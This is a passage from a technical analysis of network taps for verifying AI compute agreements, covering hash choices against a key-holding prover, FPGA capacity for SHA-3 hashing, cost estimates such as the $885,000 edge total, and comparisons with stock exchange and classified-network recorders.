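The real function uses 128-bit numbers, so guessing is hopeless, but anyone with the key can still do the calculation easily. A prover with the key could therefore prepare the innocent frame that the declared model would produce, then send a different frame with the same digest. It would need to adjust only 16 bytes of the sent frame to make the digests match. The innocent frame would then pass both the hash check and an exact replay.

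AMD's microcode check failed for a similar reason. It used a message authentication code as a hash function, even though attackers could learn the key.

SipHash isn't vulnerable to such simple algebra, but its designers made it for use with a secret key, not to resist someone who knows the key. SipHash-1-3, the version that did best in the tests, also mixes the data fewer times than SipHash-2-4. A verifier shouldn't rely on it to bind a prover who has the key.

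An AES-GMAC recorder would also need a new nonce for every digest, even if the prover doesn't have the key. If the recorder reuses a nonce so that identical frames get identical digests, the masks on two digests cancel out. The prover knows the frames and sees the digests through its splitter, so it can then solve for the secret number.

The verifier could instead reveal each key after using it, for example by changing keys every hour and giving the prover the old one. With the old key, however, the prover could construct an innocent frame to fit a digest already in the log. To prevent this, the prover would have to commit to its own copy of the hour's traffic before receiving the key, using an unkeyed hash function such as SHA-3. The verifier would also have to commit to the key in advance, so that it couldn't choose one afterwards to explain suspicious digests.

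That arrangement could bind the prover, but it would leave the prover exposed for an hour at a time. At one 128-bit digest for every 1,500-byte frame, a full link produces about 1.9 terabytes of digests an hour. A malicious recorder could send out a one-terabyte model disguised as digests before the prover could check them.

An unkeyed function with a 256-bit digest avoids these problems. Amodo Design wanted a key to show where the digests came from, but the recorder can do this by signing them in batches. One candidate is BLAKE3, which is fast on large inputs and so would suit hashing packets in groups. But Amodo Design tested only one frame at a time, and the server would still have to receive every small frame separately. The other obvious candidate is SHA-3 on an FPGA.

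### How much of an FPGA the work would take

Amodo Design left an FPGA version for later work and doesn't appear to have published one since. The main estimate comes from *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, which Cankaya wrote in April 2026 with substantial contributions from Anjay Friedman and Mauricio Baker.

Cankaya starts from a published SHA-3 circuit that hashes 34 gigabits per second and uses about 5,500 of an FPGA's lookup tables. Twelve copies would hash about 410 gigabits per second and use 66,000 tables, or 13% of those on the Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P, a mid-range chip that costs around $4,000. Circuits to separate payloads from headers would take another 5–10%, for a total of less than a quarter of the chip.

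This estimate assumes that the circuits always hash full blocks of data. SHA-3 with a 256-bit digest processes 136 bytes at a time, and a 64-byte frame hashed on its own still takes a whole block. With one frame per block, the twelve copies could process about 375 million of the 595 million frames that might arrive each second. Twenty copies would be enough, and with the header circuits they would occupy 26–31% of the chip. So the FPGA should have room even for the traffic that the server couldn't handle.

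Even if the logic fits on the chip, the device may not work. In *SCENIC*, Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues (2026) attribute the lower speeds of FPGA network cards built for research to complex designs and limited clock frequencies. Their own card reaches 200 gigabits per second on a newer chip and 100 on UltraScale+ chips. A recorder's task is simpler than a full network card's, but a KU15P recorder would still need enough fast connections to take in all the traffic.

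There is better evidence that an FPGA can receive data at this speed. The FETA project's *Results and deployment* describes a successful laboratory test of a 400-gigabit traffic probe and a live-network trial of a version with two 100-gigabit connections. According to CESNET's *Results and deployment*, the 400-gigabit version can run on a commercial card, the XpressSX AGI-FH400G. The probe tracks connections and helps detect unusual traffic, so the test doesn't show that it could hash every payload.

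### The $885,000 estimate

The cost of recording a data center's outside traffic depends on how much there is. Cankaya bases his estimate on DeepSeek's published speeds for serving its models and assumes that each token takes up 250 bytes, most of it formatting.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic from 256 GPUs | 385,000 tokens per second × 250 bytes | 0.77 Gbit/s |
| Traffic from 200,000 GPUs | 0.77 Gbit/s × 781 | 600 Gbit/s |
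| Allowance for other traffic | 600 Gbit/s × 100 | 60 Tbit/s |
| FPGAs | 60 Tbit/s ÷ 400 Gbit/s = 150, at $5,000 each | $750,000 |
| Transceivers | 2 per FPGA = 300, at $450 each | $135,000 |
| Total | | $885,000 |

Cankaya compares the total with the roughly $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 GPUs. The materials would add about 0.01%.

The factor of 100 is a guess, because Cankaya had no data on what else crosses the edge of a real AI data center. Even at 2,000 tokens per second from each GPU, the gateway's worst case, the answers would total only 800 gigabits per second, or one seventy-fifth of the planned capacity.

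The estimate excludes development, the physical security needed to stop the prover from bypassing the taps, and a second set of FPGAs from another supplier. But even if the total were ten times as high, it would be only about 0.1% of the data center's cost, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the edge. The KU15P's family has an RSA flaw that requires protective settings, so the cheapest suitable chip may not be the best choice.

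### Why links inside the cluster are harder

Taps inside the data center could detect undeclared work that the gateway misses. They would cover the storage network, which loads models and training data, and the compute network, which GPUs use to exchange intermediate results.

The main difficulty is the volume of traffic. Cankaya estimates that the links between one 256-GPU unit and the others could carry 204.8 terabits per second, about 266,000 times the traffic he expects that unit to exchange with the outside world. Because this is too much to store, he proposes a splitter on every link and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA. Capturing 0.01% of the traffic would give the FPGA about 20 gigabits per second to process.

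Sparse sampling can still be effective. As with the gateway's log, 3,200 random pieces would probably expose undeclared work that made up one piece in 1,000, and a sampler taking one piece per second would collect them in less than an hour. But the verifier would have to check each piece by rerunning part of the declared work, and a rerun with slightly different rounding gives a completely different hash. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps may have to store the raw samples. They would then hold the prover's confidential data, which would make a break-in much more serious.

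Many of the busiest links are copper, so passive optical splitters can't copy their traffic. A tap on copper has to turn the electrical signal into data first. Cankaya considers either switch chips with an extra monitoring output or added components that restore and copy the signal. Both options need a manufacturer's help and at least a year before production, and the second also slows the link.

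This gap may widen as companies connect more GPUs by copper. Cankaya expects that a rack of NVIDIA's planned 576-GPU system could pretrain a model comparable to today's frontier models without the GPUs sending data to each other over an optical link. Google's clusters have a similar gap at a larger scale, because more than 9,000 of its AI chips can work together without sending traffic over the links between clusters.

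An optical splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the main signal by about 0.46 decibels, plus small losses in the splitter and its joints. Many short links have little light to spare. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers that show wide variation in received light, and concludes that a loss of half a decibel would noticeably increase failures across a large network. Some links would need new transceivers and fiber. He estimates the cost of these upgrades at about 0.1% of a data center's cost if the owner orders suitable parts from the start, and about 1% for a full retrofit.

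Confidential computing could also prevent the prover from decrypting what a tap records for the verifier, if trusted execution environments encrypt the internal traffic and keep the keys. Most frontier AI systems still leave this traffic unencrypted, according to Cankaya, but NVIDIA is moving toward encrypting it.

| Where the taps go | Cankaya's estimate, as a share of the data center's cost | For a $9.3 billion data center |
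|---|---|---|
| Edge | about 0.01% | $0.9 million |
| Storage network | 0.3–0.5%, or 0.6–0.75% in an appendix | $28–70 million |
| Optical part of the compute network | 0.2–1.5% | $19–140 million |

The two storage ranges appear to describe different cases. The parts cost $35,000–60,000 for each 256-GPU unit, or 0.3–0.5% of its $12 million price. If the owner also has to replace transceivers, that adds about $40,000 and brings the total to 0.6–0.75%, assuming the taps use the cheaper receivers.

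Both ranges may be too low. Cankaya allows three to six FPGAs for 3 terabits per second of storage traffic, but his edge estimate uses one FPGA for every 400 gigabits per second. At that rate, the storage traffic would need eight FPGAs, and the cost would be 0.5–0.6% without new transceivers and up to 0.9% with them.

Supply could limit taps on the compute network more than price. Cankaya assumes the world now has 15 million H100-equivalent chips, which would need about 58,600 optical switches at one for each 256-GPU unit. His own total of 390,600 switches matches the 100 million chips he expects by 2027. Manufacturers made about 10,000 such switches in 2023, and a forecast he cites puts the number above 50,000 by 2029. He therefore recommends starting with the edge, then adding storage and finally the compute network.

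### Stock exchanges and classified networks

Cankaya argues that the necessary technology already works in high-stakes settings. His main example is the German stock exchange Deutsche Börse, which uses dozens of FPGA-based devices from Arista Networks to copy and timestamp trading traffic. European and US trading rules require detailed records, and traders who break the rules have reason to hide it.

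According to Cankaya, Napatech sells FPGA network cards that capture two 200-gigabit connections without losing data, and LDA sells the NeoTap X, which records a 100-gigabit link on 60 terabytes of built-in storage. At full speed, that storage would fill up in 80 minutes, so a long-term recorder would keep only hashes.

Cankaya also lists NEOX Networks' PacketRaven among the FPGA taps, but *PacketRaven Network TAP* describes a modular version that works without power, using prisms to split the light on links of up to 400 gigabits per second. It can also block signals from the monitoring side. This version supports the case for passive splitters, but it can't hash traffic because it has no power.

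The example from classified networks is the SDoT network card from the German company Infodas. Cankaya reports that a secure facility configures the card's FPGA after manufacture, which protects against the chip factory in the same way as Precursor's late binding. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified up to SECRET. In his later draft, Cankaya also mentions the use of such FPGAs in air-defense communications.

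These examples are good evidence that FPGAs can record fast traffic reliably and that a government can secure the supply of a specialized network card. But Cankaya goes too far in describing them as systems that mutually distrustful parties already operate. A stock exchange controls its own building and recorders, which the traders it watches can't physically access. The exchange can also read the orders it records. In an AI agreement, the suspected party would own the building, and the verifier would see only hashes.

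A classified network is even less like an AI agreement. One government approves the card and decides who may install it, and its allies accept that approval. The card has to keep out foreign attackers, but no rival has to trust its records.
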